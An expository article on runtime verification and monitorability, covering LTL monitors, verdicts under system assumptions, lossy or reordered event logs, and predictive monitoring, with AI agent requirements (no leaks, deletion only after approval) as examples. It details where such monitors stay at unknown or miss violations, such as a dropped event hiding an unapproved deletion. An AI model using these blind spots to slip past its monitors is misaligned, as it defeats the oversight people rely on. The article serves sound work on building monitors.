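# Monitorability under system assumptions and unreliable observation

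## What a monitor can decide from a finite trace

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. The system emits events, and a separate program, the monitor, reads them one at a time. After each event, the monitor reports whether the run has already met a given requirement, has already broken it, or has done neither. Runtime verification complements model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model of the system in advance. According to *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007), model checking determines whether all executions of a system lie within the set that the requirement permits, while runtime verification determines whether one particular execution does. Checking one execution is usually far easier computationally, and it is possible even for a black box, a system of which nobody has a model. However,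 a monitor does not check executions that never occurred, and it leaves stopping or repairing the system to other components.

AI agents that act through software tools are natural candidates for this treatment. Each tool call, each approval by a person and each reply from a server can leave an event in a log, while nobody has an exact model of the neural network that chooses the next call. (AI developers also use "monitorability" for how far a model's written reasoning reveals its behaviour; here the word has its formal sense, defined below.)

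### Traces and temporal logic

An event is the set of atomic propositions, such as delete or approve, that hold at one recorded step. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of events, and a prefix is a finite beginning of a trace. A property P is the set of infinite traces that meet a requirement.

Runs are modelled as infinite traces, even though every log is finite, because many systems have no planned end and a log shows only the run so far. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, therefore keep infinite traces and reject, for monitoring, the variants of temporal logic that treat a finite trace as a completed run. An agent session that does end can be modelled the same way by repeating its last event, *ended*, forever.

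Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for writing such requirements down. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X p (next) holds at a step if p holds at the following step. With G, defined below, G(edit → X test) requires a test run immediately after every edit.
- F p (eventually) holds if p holds now or at some later step. F report requires the agent to file a report at some point.
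- G p (always) holds if p holds now and at every later step. G ¬leak forbids the agent ever to leak a secret.
- p U q (until) holds if q holds now or later and p holds at every step before that. (¬delete) U approve requires an approval to come, with no deletion before it.
- p W q (until, or forever) holds if p U q holds or if p holds forever. (¬delete) W approve also forbids deletion before approval, but a run in which nobody ever approves and nothing ever disappears complies.

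A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first event. Operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. GF heartbeat means that every step is followed by a heartbeat, so there are infinitely many, whereas FG idle means that from some step on the agent stays idle forever. In the examples below, delete and approve never occur in the same event, and neither do req (a request) and ack (its acknowledgement).

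### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

Suppose the monitor has read a finite trace u. The run may continue with any infinite trace w, and two cases are conclusive:

- u is a good prefix for P if uw ∈ P for every infinite trace w;
- u is a bad prefix for P if uw ∉ P for every infinite trace w.

The monitor's verdict is true on a good prefix, false on a bad one and unknown on all others. For G ¬leak, the verdict turns false at the first leak and can never turn true, because a leak could still occur after any leak-free prefix. For F report, it turns true at the first report and can never turn false, because a report could still occur later. True and false verdicts are permanent, since every extension of a good prefix is good, and likewise for bad prefixes. The monitor gives such a verdict on the shortest good or bad prefix of the trace.

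Bauer and colleagues argue that two truth values would mislead. A two-valued reading of F report on finite traces would give false until the report arrives and true afterwards, so an alarm raised in the first minute would not show that the property had been violated. Amjad and colleagues read unknown as the absence of a truth value, and it should not be treated as a third one. In their example, F a and F ¬a are both unknown before any event has arrived, yet "F a or F ¬a" is true, because the first event must satisfy either a or ¬a. But "F b or F ¬c" is unknown, as are both its halves. No rule for combining two unknowns can get both cases right, so a monitor that judges the parts of a formula separately and merges the results will miss verdicts that the prefix already justifies.

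The construction of Bauer and colleagues avoids this by working from the whole formula. It starts from two automata over infinite traces, one accepting those that satisfy the formula and the other those that violate it. A state is live if its automaton accepts some continuation from it. The monitor follows both automata in parallel along the prefix. If no state reached in the first automaton is live, no satisfying continuation exists and the verdict is false. If no state reached in the second is live, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is unknown. Making the automata deterministic yields a finite-state machine with a verdict attached to each state, and standard minimisation gives the smallest such machine. Its worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the construction runs only once, before monitoring begins. For (¬delete) W approve, the machine has three states.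 It starts in unknown, moves to true on approve or false on delete, and then stays there.

### Which requirements are monitorable

A property P is monitorable in the classical sense if every finite trace u has a finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix for P. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010), Pnueli and Zaks were the first to formalise the idea, for one given prefix, and the version that quantifies over all prefixes came later. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) reports that no definition is generally accepted, but most work on assumptions and defective records builds on this one. The definition guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible. For example, if an agent never deletes anything and never obtains approval, its monitor stays at unknown forever, although the requirement is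 monitorable.

The requirement (¬delete) W approve is monitorable. If u contains an approval with no deletion before it, u is good. If u contains a deletion with no approval before it, u is bad. If u contains neither event, adding approve makes it good and adding delete makes it bad. The requirement is also a safety property, meaning that every trace outside P has a bad prefix. Any trace that violates it contains a first deletion with no approval before it, and the prefix ending at that deletion is bad. The requirement is not a co-safety property, which would require every trace inside P to have a good prefix. The trace in which neither event ever occurs satisfies the requirement, but none of its finite prefixes is good.

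Replacing W with U changes the requirement from a safety property to a co-safety property. A run in which neither delete nor approve ever occurs now violates the requirement, but no finite prefix of the run proves the violation, so (¬delete) U approve is not a safety property. The two formulas still have the same good prefixes and the same bad prefixes, and therefore the same three-state monitor. They differ only on runs with neither event, and the monitor never reaches a verdict on those runs.

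Every safety property is monitorable. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give a short proof. For any finite trace u, if every continuation of u stays in P, then u is already good. Otherwise, some continuation w takes the trace out of P, and by the definition of safety uw has a bad prefix x. If x is no longer than u, then u is bad too. If x is longer, it extends u to a trace with a verdict. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes, so every co-safety property is monitorable too. Amjad and colleagues checked both results in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

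Conjunctions, disjunctions and negations of monitorable properties are also monitorable. For a conjunction of two properties, one extends the prefix until the first has a verdict, then extends it further until the second has one. The first verdict is permanent, so the two verdicts together decide the conjunction. This works only for finitely many properties. For example, "at least i heartbeats occur" is monitorable for each number i, but the conjunction over all i is GF heartbeat, which is not monitorable. The following table applies Bollig's classification of common formulas to agent requirements and adds the request requirement.

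| Requirement | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬leak | yes | no | yes |
| F report | no | yes | yes |
| X log (the second event is a log entry) | yes | yes | yes |
| (¬delete) W approve | yes | no | yes |
| (¬delete) U approve | no | yes | yes |
| F report ∨ G sandboxed | no | no | yes |
| GF heartbeat | no | no | no |
| FG idle | no | no | no |
| G(req → F ack) | no | no | no |

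The sixth row shows that a monitorable property need not be a safety or co-safety property. No finite prefix proves a violation, because an agent that has left its sandbox may still file the report. If the agent stays inside and never reports, it satisfies the requirement, but no finite prefix proves that either. The requirement is still monitorable because a report is always possible as the next event and would prove that the requirement is satisfied.

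The last row, "every request is eventually acknowledged", is the standard negative example. Take any finite trace u. If the system emits ack forever after u, every request in u is acknowledged and the requirement holds. If the system emits req forever instead, the requirement fails. So u is neither good nor bad, and since u was arbitrary, no good or bad prefix exists. The monitor therefore always outputs unknown, however many requests are pending. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property. An engineer can instead require an acknowledgement within three steps, G(req → (X ack ∨ XX ack ∨ XXX ack)). This stricter requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation at the third event after the request, but it also rejects a system that acknowledges the request at the fourth.

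Some non-monitorable properties still allow a verdict on some traces. An example, similar in form to one in Bauer, is "begin with a backup and from then on send infinitely many heartbeats", written backup ∧ X GF heartbeat. If the first event is not a backup, the verdict is immediately false. If it is a backup, the monitor enters a state where the verdict is unknown and from which it can never reach true or false. One reachable state of this kind makes a property non-monitorable, so monitorability can be decided for any LTL formula by building its monitor and searching for such states. Bollig reports that the decision problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that exponential memory is enough to solve it.

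### The two idealisations

The argument against G(req → F ack) used two continuations, ack forever and req forever, without checking whether the system could produce either. The classical definition does not require this check. Bollig lists the definition's premises explicitly. The first idealisation among them is that the system is the most permissive one, able to generate any infinite trace. Another premise is that the observer sees every proposition.

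The classical definition is too permissive for an agent session. If the log reads req, ended, the classical verdict is still unknown, because the definition allows an ack after ended. Anyone who knows that ended is always final can rule out a later ack and conclude that the request will never be answered. This knowledge is expressed as an assumption A, a set of traces that is supposed to contain everything the system will do. Monitorability under A restricts the classical definition to the traces in that set. In *Monitorability under assumptions*, Henzinger and Sarac (2020) write that the assumption can come from knowledge about the system itself, its environment, or another monitor connected to the first.

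The second idealisation is that every event reaches the monitor once, intact and in order. *Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels* observes that earlier work had mostly settled what can be monitored over ideal channels, but that remote monitoring often has to use unreliable ones. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and dropped telemetry from unmanned aircraft that causes spurious readings, so engineers have to tune the monitors by hand. In the agent example, if the run was approve, delete and the two events arrive in the opposite order, the monitor for (¬delete) W approve permanently reports a violation, although the agent complied. The monitor can also miss a real violation, since if the run was delete, approve and the first event is lost, it reports that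 the agent followed the rule.

An observation relation describes such defects by linking each sequence of events that may have occurred to every record the monitor may receive of it. It also covers events that the log omits by design. Bollig's more general definition allows for a known system and partial observation. The verdict is true if the requirement holds on every execution of the system compatible with what the observer has seen, and false if it holds on none. If any trace is possible and the record is perfect, the compatible executions are the continuations of u, and the verdicts are the classical ones. For a given record, an assumption about the system removes executions from the compatible set, and a channel that loses or reorders events adds executions to it.

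## Monitorability when the system's behaviour is partly known

The definition of monitorability represents knowledge about a system, such as that a session never resumes after it has ended, as an assumption A, which is a set of traces. Henzinger and Sarac first adapt the notions of good and bad prefix. Let Pref(A) be the set of finite prefixes of traces in A, and let s be in Pref(A).

- s positively determines P under A if every trace in A that begins with s belongs to P.
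- s negatively determines P under A if no trace in A that begins with s belongs to P.

P is monitorable under A if every s in Pref(A) has a finite continuation r such that sr is in Pref(A) and determines P under A, positively or negatively. Mon(A) is the set of properties monitorable under A. If A contains every infinite trace, Mon(A) consists of the classically monitorable properties. The condition that sr stays in Pref(A) excludes verdicts that only an impossible event could trigger.

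For the agent session, let A contain every trace in which ended, once it occurs, repeats forever, written as G(ended → X ended). Any allowed prefix without ended can continue with ended. The verdict is then false if a request is pending and true otherwise. So the standard example of a non-monitorable requirement belongs to Mon(A), assuming only that sessions do not resume.

### A server that hangs

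Henzinger and Sarac consider the same requirement but assume instead that if a second request arrives before the system has acknowledged the first, no acknowledgement will ever follow. A server that can hold only one pending request, and hangs when another arrives, would behave this way. As a formula, the assumption is G(req → X((¬req) W (ack ∨ G ¬ack))). The formula printed in the paper lacks the X, which makes it much stronger, because it would rule out any acknowledgement after any request. At a step where req holds, ¬req and ack are both false, so without the X the formula can hold only if G ¬ack already holds at that step.

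For any s in Pref(A), the extension s·req·req is also in Pref(A), because the system may then emit other events forever and never acknowledge anything. This extension negatively determines the requirement, because two requests have arrived with no acknowledgement between them, so the last one will stay unanswered. Every allowed prefix therefore has a continuation with a verdict.

The only verdict this monitor can reach is false. Since req·req remains possible after every prefix, no prefix positively determines the requirement. The monitor therefore stays at unknown forever if the server promptly acknowledges each request, or if it receives one request and then falls silent. Assuming that sessions do not resume gives a better monitor, which can reach either verdict, but only when a session ends. If we also assume that every session ends, say because of a step limit, the monitor reaches a verdict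 on every run. Membership in Mon(A) does not distinguish these three cases, but an older notion does.

### Safety relative to an assumption

The idea of judging a requirement only against traces that can occur comes from work on real-time systems, in which each event carries a time stamp. Henzinger (1991), in *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, studied requirements such as "an acknowledgement follows every request within ten seconds". Whether a finite record can prove a violation depends on what one assumes about the clock:

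- If time stamps may be arbitrary, no record proves a violation. After a request stamped 0 and another event stamped 11, an acknowledgement stamped 5 could still arrive.
- If time stamps never decrease, the event stamped 11 proves the violation. But the clock could stop at 0, and then a run without any acknowledgement violates the requirement while an acknowledgement stamped 0 always remains possible.
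- If time stamps also grow beyond every bound, every violation shows in some finite prefix.

A requirement with no bad prefix is a liveness property. "Within ten seconds" is therefore a liveness property if one assumes nothing about time, and a safety property if one assumes that time advances. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) is about this difference. Without a deadline, "eventually" remains a liveness property even if one assumes that time advances.

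In the terms used here, P is a safety property relative to A if every trace in A that violates P has a prefix that negatively determines P under A. Henzinger and Sarac also define P as a co-safety property relative to A if every trace in A that satisfies P has a prefix that positively determines P under A. With the step limit, the response requirement is both, since every run gets a verdict. With the server that hangs, it is neither, because no prefix of the run with one request and then silence proves the violation, and no prefix of the run with prompt acknowledgements proves that the requirement is satisfied.

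The same notion is useful outside monitoring. Kupferman and Vardi, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, take A to be the set of all runs of a modelled system and want a model checker to return a short finite counterexample instead of an infinite one. In their example, some input drives a system into an error state in which it stops sending responses. The prefix that leads there is bad relative to the system, though not in the classical sense, and it shows the developer when the error occurred. They also consider a weaker condition, which counts a prefix as bad if almost all its continuations in the system violate the requirement. For example, suppose a program must eventually stop allocating memory but has reached a state in which every request triggers an allocation. Requests might cease, but under random input the probability of that is zero. For LTL formulas, deciding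 whether a prefix that meets the weaker condition exists is exponentially easier than deciding whether a strictly bad one does. A monitor that used the weaker condition could report a violation on a run that satisfies the requirement, but such runs have probability zero if the system's inputs are random in the way the model describes.

### What carries over from the classical theory

Every safety property relative to A is monitorable under A. The classical proof still works when restricted to continuations in A. Swapping satisfaction and violation in this proof shows that every co-safety property relative to A is also monitorable under A.

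Mon(A) is also closed under negation, conjunction and disjunction, because a prefix that determines one property under A is still in Pref(A), so one can extend it until it also determines the other. Hence every finite boolean combination of properties that are safe or co-safe relative to A is monitorable under A. The converse is false, since the response requirement is monitorable under the assumption about the hanging server but is not such a combination.

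An assumption often helps by guaranteeing the part of a requirement that no finite prefix could settle. Consider "the agent files a report and retries only finitely often", F report ∧ FG ¬retry, adapted from an example in Henzinger and Sarac. It is not classically monitorable, because retries may always resume or cease. Suppose the engineer knows that the agent's software eventually stops retrying, but not after how many attempts. The assumption is then FG ¬retry, and the requirement is satisfied once the agent files a report, so it is a co-safety property relative to this assumption.

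A new definition is needed because monitorability of P under A differs from classical monitorability of P ∩ A. Henzinger and Sarac show that neither implies the other. In the example with the retries, P ∩ A is P itself, which is not classically monitorable although P belongs to Mon(A). For the opposite case, let the requirement be FG idle and the assumption G ¬leak. The conjunction G ¬leak ∧ FG idle is classically monitorable, because a leak can follow any prefix and would make the conjunction false. Under the assumption, no leak can occur. After any allowed prefix the agent may still idle forever or work forever, so FG idle is not monitorable under G ¬leak.

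### When more knowledge removes monitorability

Strengthening an assumption, which shrinks the set of possible traces, can make a monitorable requirement unmonitorable. With no assumption, G ¬leak ∧ FG idle is monitorable, because a leak is always possible and would violate it. If an engineer proves that the sandbox makes leaks impossible, we can assume G ¬leak. The requirement then reduces to FG idle and is no longer monitorable. Two assumptions can also each preserve monitorability but remove it when combined. Suppose the agent has two channels and must leak through neither and eventually stay idle. If we know only that one channel is sealed, the requirement is still monitorable, because a leak through the other would violate it. If we know that both are sealed, it is not monitorable.

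If s positively determines P under A, then it does so under every smaller assumption that still allows s, because there are fewer continuations to check. On any run that remains possible, a monitor that uses the smaller assumption gives every verdict that a monitor using A gives, and never later. Monitorability can still be lost, because it requires some continuation with a verdict, and the proof about the sandbox ruled out the only such continuations. Monitorability is therefore a poor measure of how useful an assumption is. An engineer comparing two assumptions should look at the verdicts on the runs that the system can produce.

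Relative safety, by contrast, still holds when the assumption A shrinks. It requires every violating trace in A to have a prefix that proves the violation, so removing traces from A only removes requirements. A prefix that proves a violation relative to A still proves it relative to any smaller assumption that contains the violating trace. Henzinger proved this for safety in 1991, and Henzinger and Sarac extend it to co-safety and to boolean combinations of the two.

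Henzinger and Sarac give a sufficient condition for monitorability in general to be preserved when an assumption A is replaced by a smaller assumption B. B may exclude only traces that violate P, and B must itself be monitorable under A. Whenever a prefix proves that a run has left B, a strictly shorter prefix must already have proved that the run violates P. The sandbox fails this last requirement because the same leak breaks both the assumption and the property being monitored.

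Less surprisingly, weakening an assumption can also destroy monitorability. The requirement F report ∧ G(req → F ack) is monitorable under the assumption that the system acknowledges every request, since a report then satisfies it. Without the assumption, no prefix determines whether it holds. A requirement P that is monitorable under an assumption B remains monitorable under a weaker assumption A if B excludes only traces that violate P and is itself monitorable under A. Any prefix can then be extended until B has a verdict. If B is violated, so is P. If B is certain to hold, the verdicts available under B are also available under A. In the example, B is G(req → F ack), which excludes only violating traces but is not monitorable without an assumption.

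### Combining assumptions

An engineer who is unsure which of two assumptions, A or B, holds can rely only on their union, A ∪ B, and Henzinger and Sarac regard the union as a natural way to arrive at weak assumptions. But a requirement can be monitorable under A and under B without being monitorable under A ∪ B. Their counterexample can be restated with two servers, a and b. The requirement is that at least one of them keeps sending heartbeats forever, GF a ∨ GF b. The system may send a failover message at some point.

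Suppose one engineer assumes that server a never stops sending after a failover. The failover message then settles the requirement as true. A colleague assumes that b will eventually stop in any case, and that a will also stop after a failover. The same message then settles the requirement as false. If we know only that one of the two assumptions is right, then after a failover the run may contain infinitely many heartbeats from a, or only finitely many from each server. No finite log can distinguish these cases, so the monitor's verdict stays unknown forever.

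The problem is that the two assumptions lead to contradictory verdicts on the same log. Henzinger and Sarac call A and B compatible with respect to P if no prefix that positively determines P under one of them has an extension that negatively determines P under the other. If P is monitorable under each of two compatible assumptions, it is also monitorable under their union. Any prefix allowed by A can be extended to one with a verdict under A, say true. If B does not allow the extended prefix, all its continuations in the union lie in A and the verdict stands. If B does allow it, it can be extended further to a prefix with a verdict under B, which by compatibility must also be true. Every continuation then satisfies P, whichever assumption it comes from. In particular, two assumptions under which every verdict is false are always compatible, so one can safely combine two descriptions of how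 a system fails.

### Deriving an assumption from the requirement

The assumptions so far have come from knowledge about a system, but Henzinger and Sarac also ask whether one can compute a suitable assumption from P alone, and they give three constructions. All three start from the undecided runs, the traces with neither a good nor a bad prefix, on which the classical monitor never reaches a verdict. In the usual topology on infinite traces, two traces are close if they share a long prefix. Safety properties are then the closed sets, co-safety properties are the open sets, and the undecided runs form the boundary of P. P can have undecided runs and still be monitorable. Monitorability fails only if some prefix has only undecided continuations. Such a prefix is usually called an ugly prefix, as in *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021).

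The requirement (backup ∨ GF backup) ∧ X log, modelled on one in Henzinger and Sarac, has good, bad and ugly prefixes. It holds when the second event is a log entry and either the first event is a backup or there are infinitely many backups. If the second event is not a log entry, the requirement is violated. If the run begins with a backup and then a log entry, the requirement is satisfied. If the run begins with some other event and then a log entry, the outcome depends on whether backups recur forever, so the classical monitor can never reach a verdict. The three constructions treat the runs that continue from this last prefix differently.

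| Construction | Runs that the assumption excludes | Verdict after other, log | Resulting assumption for GF heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | those that violate P but have no bad prefix | true | GF heartbeat itself |
| Co-safety | those that satisfy P but have no good prefix | false | its complement |
| Pruning | those that never reach a point beyond which ugly prefixes are impossible | the assumption rules this log out | the empty set |

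The safety construction makes P a safety property relative to the resulting assumption, because it removes every violation that has no finite proof. The assumption cannot be enlarged without losing relative safety, since any run added back would be a violation that no prefix proves. Henzinger's thesis already contains the core idea, that the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property is safe relative to the liveness property. Every property is such an intersection, and the construction returns the liveness part of the standard decomposition. The co-safety construction instead removes every satisfying run that has no finite proof, which makes P a co-safety property relative to the result. Pruning aims only at monitorability. Its result is always a co-safety property, because each run in it reaches a prefix after which the assumption allows any continuation.

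In the example, the safety and co-safety constructions produce opposite verdicts from the same log because one excludes the bad outcomes and the other excludes the good ones. The two constructions are incompatible, as are the two engineers' beliefs about the failover.

Henzinger and Sarac illustrate pruning with a requirement about requests and reboots, (G(req → F ack) ∨ ((¬ack) U req)) ∧ F reboot. The system must reboot at some point, and either it acknowledges every request or a request comes before the first acknowledgement. If a request comes first, the second alternative holds and a reboot settles the requirement as true. If an acknowledgement comes first, the second alternative fails. The system must then acknowledge every request and reboot, which no prefix can settle, so a log with an acknowledgement before any request is ugly. Pruning excludes these runs, and also the runs with neither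 event, on which an ugly prefix stays possible forever. The remaining runs satisfy (¬ack) U req, and under this assumption the requirement reduces to F reboot. Part of the assumption is plausible, since a working server has nothing to acknowledge before the first request.

The constructions do not help with GF heartbeat, as the last column of the table shows. This requirement has no good and no bad prefix, so every prefix is ugly. The safety construction returns the requirement itself as the assumption, so the monitor may output true before the first event. The co-safety construction assumes that the heartbeats stop, and pruning leaves no runs at all. Henzinger and Sarac note that their constructions are useful only for certain classes of properties. If P has a good prefix, the co-safety and pruning constructions leave some runs that satisfy it, and if P has a bad prefix, the safety construction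 leaves some that violate it.

Better assumptions for GF heartbeat exist, but they have to come from knowledge of the system because the formula doesn't supply them. Suppose the process that sends heartbeats may fail to start but never stops once it has started. The formula F heartbeat → GF heartbeat expresses this assumption. Under it, the first heartbeat shows that the requirement is true, and a heartbeat is always possible.

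The safety and co-safety constructions can also be used as tests. If an automaton can describe P, an automaton can also describe the assumption that the safety construction produces, and checking whether one such set contains another is a routine computation. If the computed assumption contains the assumption that expresses everything an engineer knows about the system, then P is a safety property relative to that knowledge, because relative safety is preserved when the assumption is strengthened. The co-safety construction supports the same test for co-safety. Pruning does not support such a test, because a property that is monitorable under one assumption may not be monitorable under a stronger one.

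### Is there a weakest assumption?

In practice, one wants to assume as little as possible about the system. Henzinger and Sarac leave the structure of the weakest assumptions for future work, in particular the conditions under which these assumptions are unique. Their definitions already imply part of an answer, although the paper does not state it.

There is a unique weakest co-safety assumption that makes P monitorable, and pruning produces it. If a co-safety assumption contained a run with an ugly prefix, it would allow every continuation from some later point of that run, and from there the monitor, like the classical one, could never reach a verdict. A co-safety assumption that makes P monitorable must therefore exclude all such runs, and pruning gives the largest co-safety set that does.

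Outside that class, a requirement can remain monitorable under a weaker assumption. In the reboot example, (¬ack) W req allows every run that (¬ack) U req allows, as well as the runs in which neither ack nor req ever occurs. The requirement is still monitorable because every allowed prefix can continue with a request and then a reboot.

If any set of traces may serve as an assumption, a requirement that is not classically monitorable has no weakest assumption. Suppose P is monitorable under A, and add to A a single trace t from outside it. A prefix that does not lie on t has the same continuations as before. A prefix of t outside Pref(A) now has t as its only continuation, so the verdict is certain. A prefix of t inside Pref(A) has an extension with a verdict under A, and one can lengthen this extension along a trace of A until it departs from t, after which t is irrelevant. P is therefore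 monitorable under the larger assumption too. Since P is not monitorable under the set of all traces, any assumption that makes it monitorable leaves out some trace and can be weakened in the same way. The argument also works for assumptions that finite automata describe, if t eventually repeats itself. Adding one such trace does not help an engineer, so a useful theory of weakest assumptions would have to restrict the assumptions to some natural class or measure their weakness by something other than inclusion.

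No such theory seems to have appeared since. Later work has mainly studied verdicts other than true and false. In *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez study requirements whose value is a number, such as the smallest reading a sensor will ever produce. After a reading of 7, the monitor can rule out 8 as the smallest without knowing what the smallest will be. They show that assumptions affect how such requirements are classified, but leave out a systematic analysis of rich verdicts under assumptions and uncertainty. In *A monitoring-oriented theory and classification of quantitative specifications*, Sarac (2025) also studies quantities, such as a server's average response time, rather than yes-or-no questions, such as whether the server eventually grants every request.

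Ferrando and Cardoso instead assume nothing about the system. They keep the non-monitorable requirement and build a monitor that recognises ugly prefixes. The monitor stops when it reaches one, which frees memory and computing time on, say, a rover inspecting a nuclear facility. Any verdict it gives before then is a classical one and holds whatever the system does. For a requirement like the one with the backup and the log entry, this may well be better than making an assumption that nobody can justify. For GF heartbeat it is useless, since the monitor would stop before the first event.

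### Cheaper and earlier verdicts

Assumptions can also help with requirements that are monitorable without them. Some of these requirements need a monitor that counts. For example, suppose an agent must never have made more payments than it has received approvals, or received more approvals than it has filed requests. The differences between these totals can grow without limit, so no finite-state monitor is enough. A monitor can instead keep two counters, one for each difference, and output false as soon as either would fall below zero.

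Henzinger and Sarac generalise this to k + 1 kinds of event, numbered from 0 to k, and require that no event has ever occurred more often than the event with the next higher number. A monitor needs k counters, each of which it can increase by one, decrease by one and compare with zero. Earlier work on such machines shows that k − 1 are not enough. If the monitor may assume ℓ of the k inequalities, it checks only the others and needs k − ℓ counters. In the agent example, the monitor needs one counter instead of two if the payment service refuses every payment without a matching approval. The total number of counters may not fall, because checking the assumption itself takes ℓ counters. The assumption helps if another component already enforces those inequalities, or if the aim is to spread the work over several small monitors.

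Assumptions about timing can also help a monitor. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) works with time-stamped events and, in one example, assumes among other things that no event b occurs within ten time units after an event a. An a in the log therefore rules out a b for the next ten time units, and the monitor reaches its verdict earlier than it could without the assumption. If the monitor in that example cannot observe b at all, it can never reach a verdict without the assumption, but with the assumption it can output true at time 16.

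## Monitors that use a program model to give verdicts early

An engineer with a program's source code can compute an assumption about its behaviour instead of guessing one. In predictive runtime verification, a tool turns the code into a model of what the program can do, and the monitor considers only the continuations that the model allows. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) credit Zhang, Leucker and Dong with introducing this method for LTL. Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* (2012) gives a compact account of the theory.

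Let M be the set of infinite traces that the model allows. The predictive verdict for a formula φ on a prefix u is true if every trace in M that begins with u satisfies φ, in which case u positively determines φ under the assumption M. The verdict is false if every such trace violates φ, and unknown otherwise. The new elements are that the assumption comes from a program model and that a procedure turns it into a monitor.

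In the definition as printed in 2012, the conditions for true and false both hold when no trace in M begins with u, because there are no traces to check. Leucker's later slides, *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, fix this with a fourth verdict for such prefixes, which corresponds to out-of-model here.

### Between monitoring and model checking

If M contains every infinite trace, the predictive verdicts are those of the ordinary three-valued monitor. If M instead contains exactly the runs of the program, the verdict before the first event is true if and only if all runs satisfy φ, which is what model checking determines. Leucker concludes that monitoring with an exact model takes at least as much computation as model checking. The computation needed for model checking can grow exponentially with the number of variables and parallel components in the program.

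He therefore uses an over-approximation, a model that contains every run of the program and perhaps some that never occur. The engineer can choose any point between the two extremes by making the model more or less coarse. If the verdict before the first event is already true, the program needs no monitor for φ. If it is unknown, the model contains a violating run, but the program may not. Bollig warns that an offline verdict can mislead because an abstract model may include impossible executions.

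### From source code to monitor

A common abstraction is the control-flow graph. *Pink states for runtime verification*, a thesis at the University of Lübeck, uses it as its example. The graph's nodes are points in the program, and its arrows lead to the points that may come next. The graph ignores the values of variables, so it allows both continuations at every branch.

Suppose an agent removes old records by running a script. The script first logs *plan*, then *urgent* or *normal* depending on a flag, then *test*. It then checks the flag again. For an urgent job, it logs *lock*, *backup*, *detach* and *delete*. For a normal job, it logs *ask*, and a person answers with *approve* or *refuse*. The script logs *delete* only if the person approves. Every job finishes by repeating *ended* forever. The requirement is (¬delete) W approve, and urgent jobs violate it.

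The control-flow graph of this script has ten nodes. The paths for urgent and normal jobs meet again before the test, so the graph also allows a normal job to reach *lock* and an urgent job to reach *ask*, although neither can happen in the real script. Leucker's construction then works as follows.

1. Read the graph as an automaton whose transitions carry events and whose infinite paths all count as runs.
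2. Build a Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can read the trace while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the automaton for φ gets stuck if *delete* comes before *approve* and accepts every other trace. The automaton for ¬φ accepts only traces in which *delete* comes first.
3. Form the product of each automaton with the model. A state of the product is a pair of states, and an event can occur only if both components can take it.
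4. Test every product state for emptiness. A state is live if some path from it reaches a cycle through an accepting state, which means that the model still allows a run that this automaton accepts.
5. Make both products deterministic and follow them in parallel. As before, the verdict is false once the product for φ has no live state left, and true once the product for ¬φ has none.

Without the third step, this is the construction by Bauer and colleagues described earlier. The fourth verdict requires no additional construction, because a prefix is out-of-model exactly when neither product has a live state left.

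After *plan, urgent, test, lock*, the graph allows only *backup*, *detach* and *delete* before the end. The automaton for φ will get stuck at the deletion, so the verdict is false before the script has deleted anything. After *plan, normal, test, ask*, the person either approves, which satisfies the requirement, or refuses, and then the script ends without deleting, so the verdict is true before the person answers. The table gives the event number at which each monitor reaches its verdict.

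| Run | Verdict | No model | Control-flow graph | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan, urgent, test, lock, backup, detach, delete | false | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| plan, normal, test, ask, approve, delete | true | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| plan, normal, test, ask, refuse, ended, … | true | never | 4 | 2 |

On the urgent job, the graph lets the monitor give its verdict three events earlier, which may leave another component time to stop the script before it deletes the records. The exact model, which also tracks the flag, increases this lead to five events. Tracking the flag adds only two nodes here, but a program with n independent flags may need up to 2ⁿ copies of a node. On the refused job, the monitor without a model never reaches a verdict, because it can't rule out a later deletion.

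Leucker gives the worst-case size of the finished monitor as doubly exponential in the length of the formula and exponential in the size of the model. The second exponential comes from making the product deterministic. It matters when one log can lead to several states of the model, for instance because some steps leave no event in the log, which a later section covers. In the example, every log leads to a single node of the graph, and for such models the monitor's size grows only in proportion to the model's. Leucker adds that a monitor can make the product deterministic as it runs, storing only the product states that fit the current log instead of building the full machine.

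### Why a model may allow too much but not too little

Suppose M is an over-approximation and the verdict after u is true. Then every trace in M that begins with u satisfies φ. The actual run begins with u and belongs to M, so it satisfies φ. The same argument works for the verdict false. Runs that the model allows but the program never performs can change a definite verdict to unknown, and so delay or prevent it, but they cannot make a definite verdict wrong. In the example, the impossible runs in the control-flow graph delay the verdict by two events on each job.

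The argument fails if the model omits a run that the program can perform. Suppose the script also lets an on-call engineer approve an urgent job after the backup, and the model leaves this out. The run *plan, urgent, test, lock, backup, approve, detach, delete* meets the requirement, yet the monitor reports a violation at the fourth event. Only the sixth event, the approval, shows that the model was wrong. If another component stops the script as soon as it receives the verdict, the approval never occurs and nobody discovers the mistake.

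An omission can also make the monitor miss a violation. Suppose the real script sometimes deletes the records after a refusal, contrary to the model. The monitor outputs true at *ask*, and the deletion comes two events later. A classical monitor can stop reading once it reaches a verdict, but one that relies on a model should keep reading, because a later event may show that the model does not fit the script.

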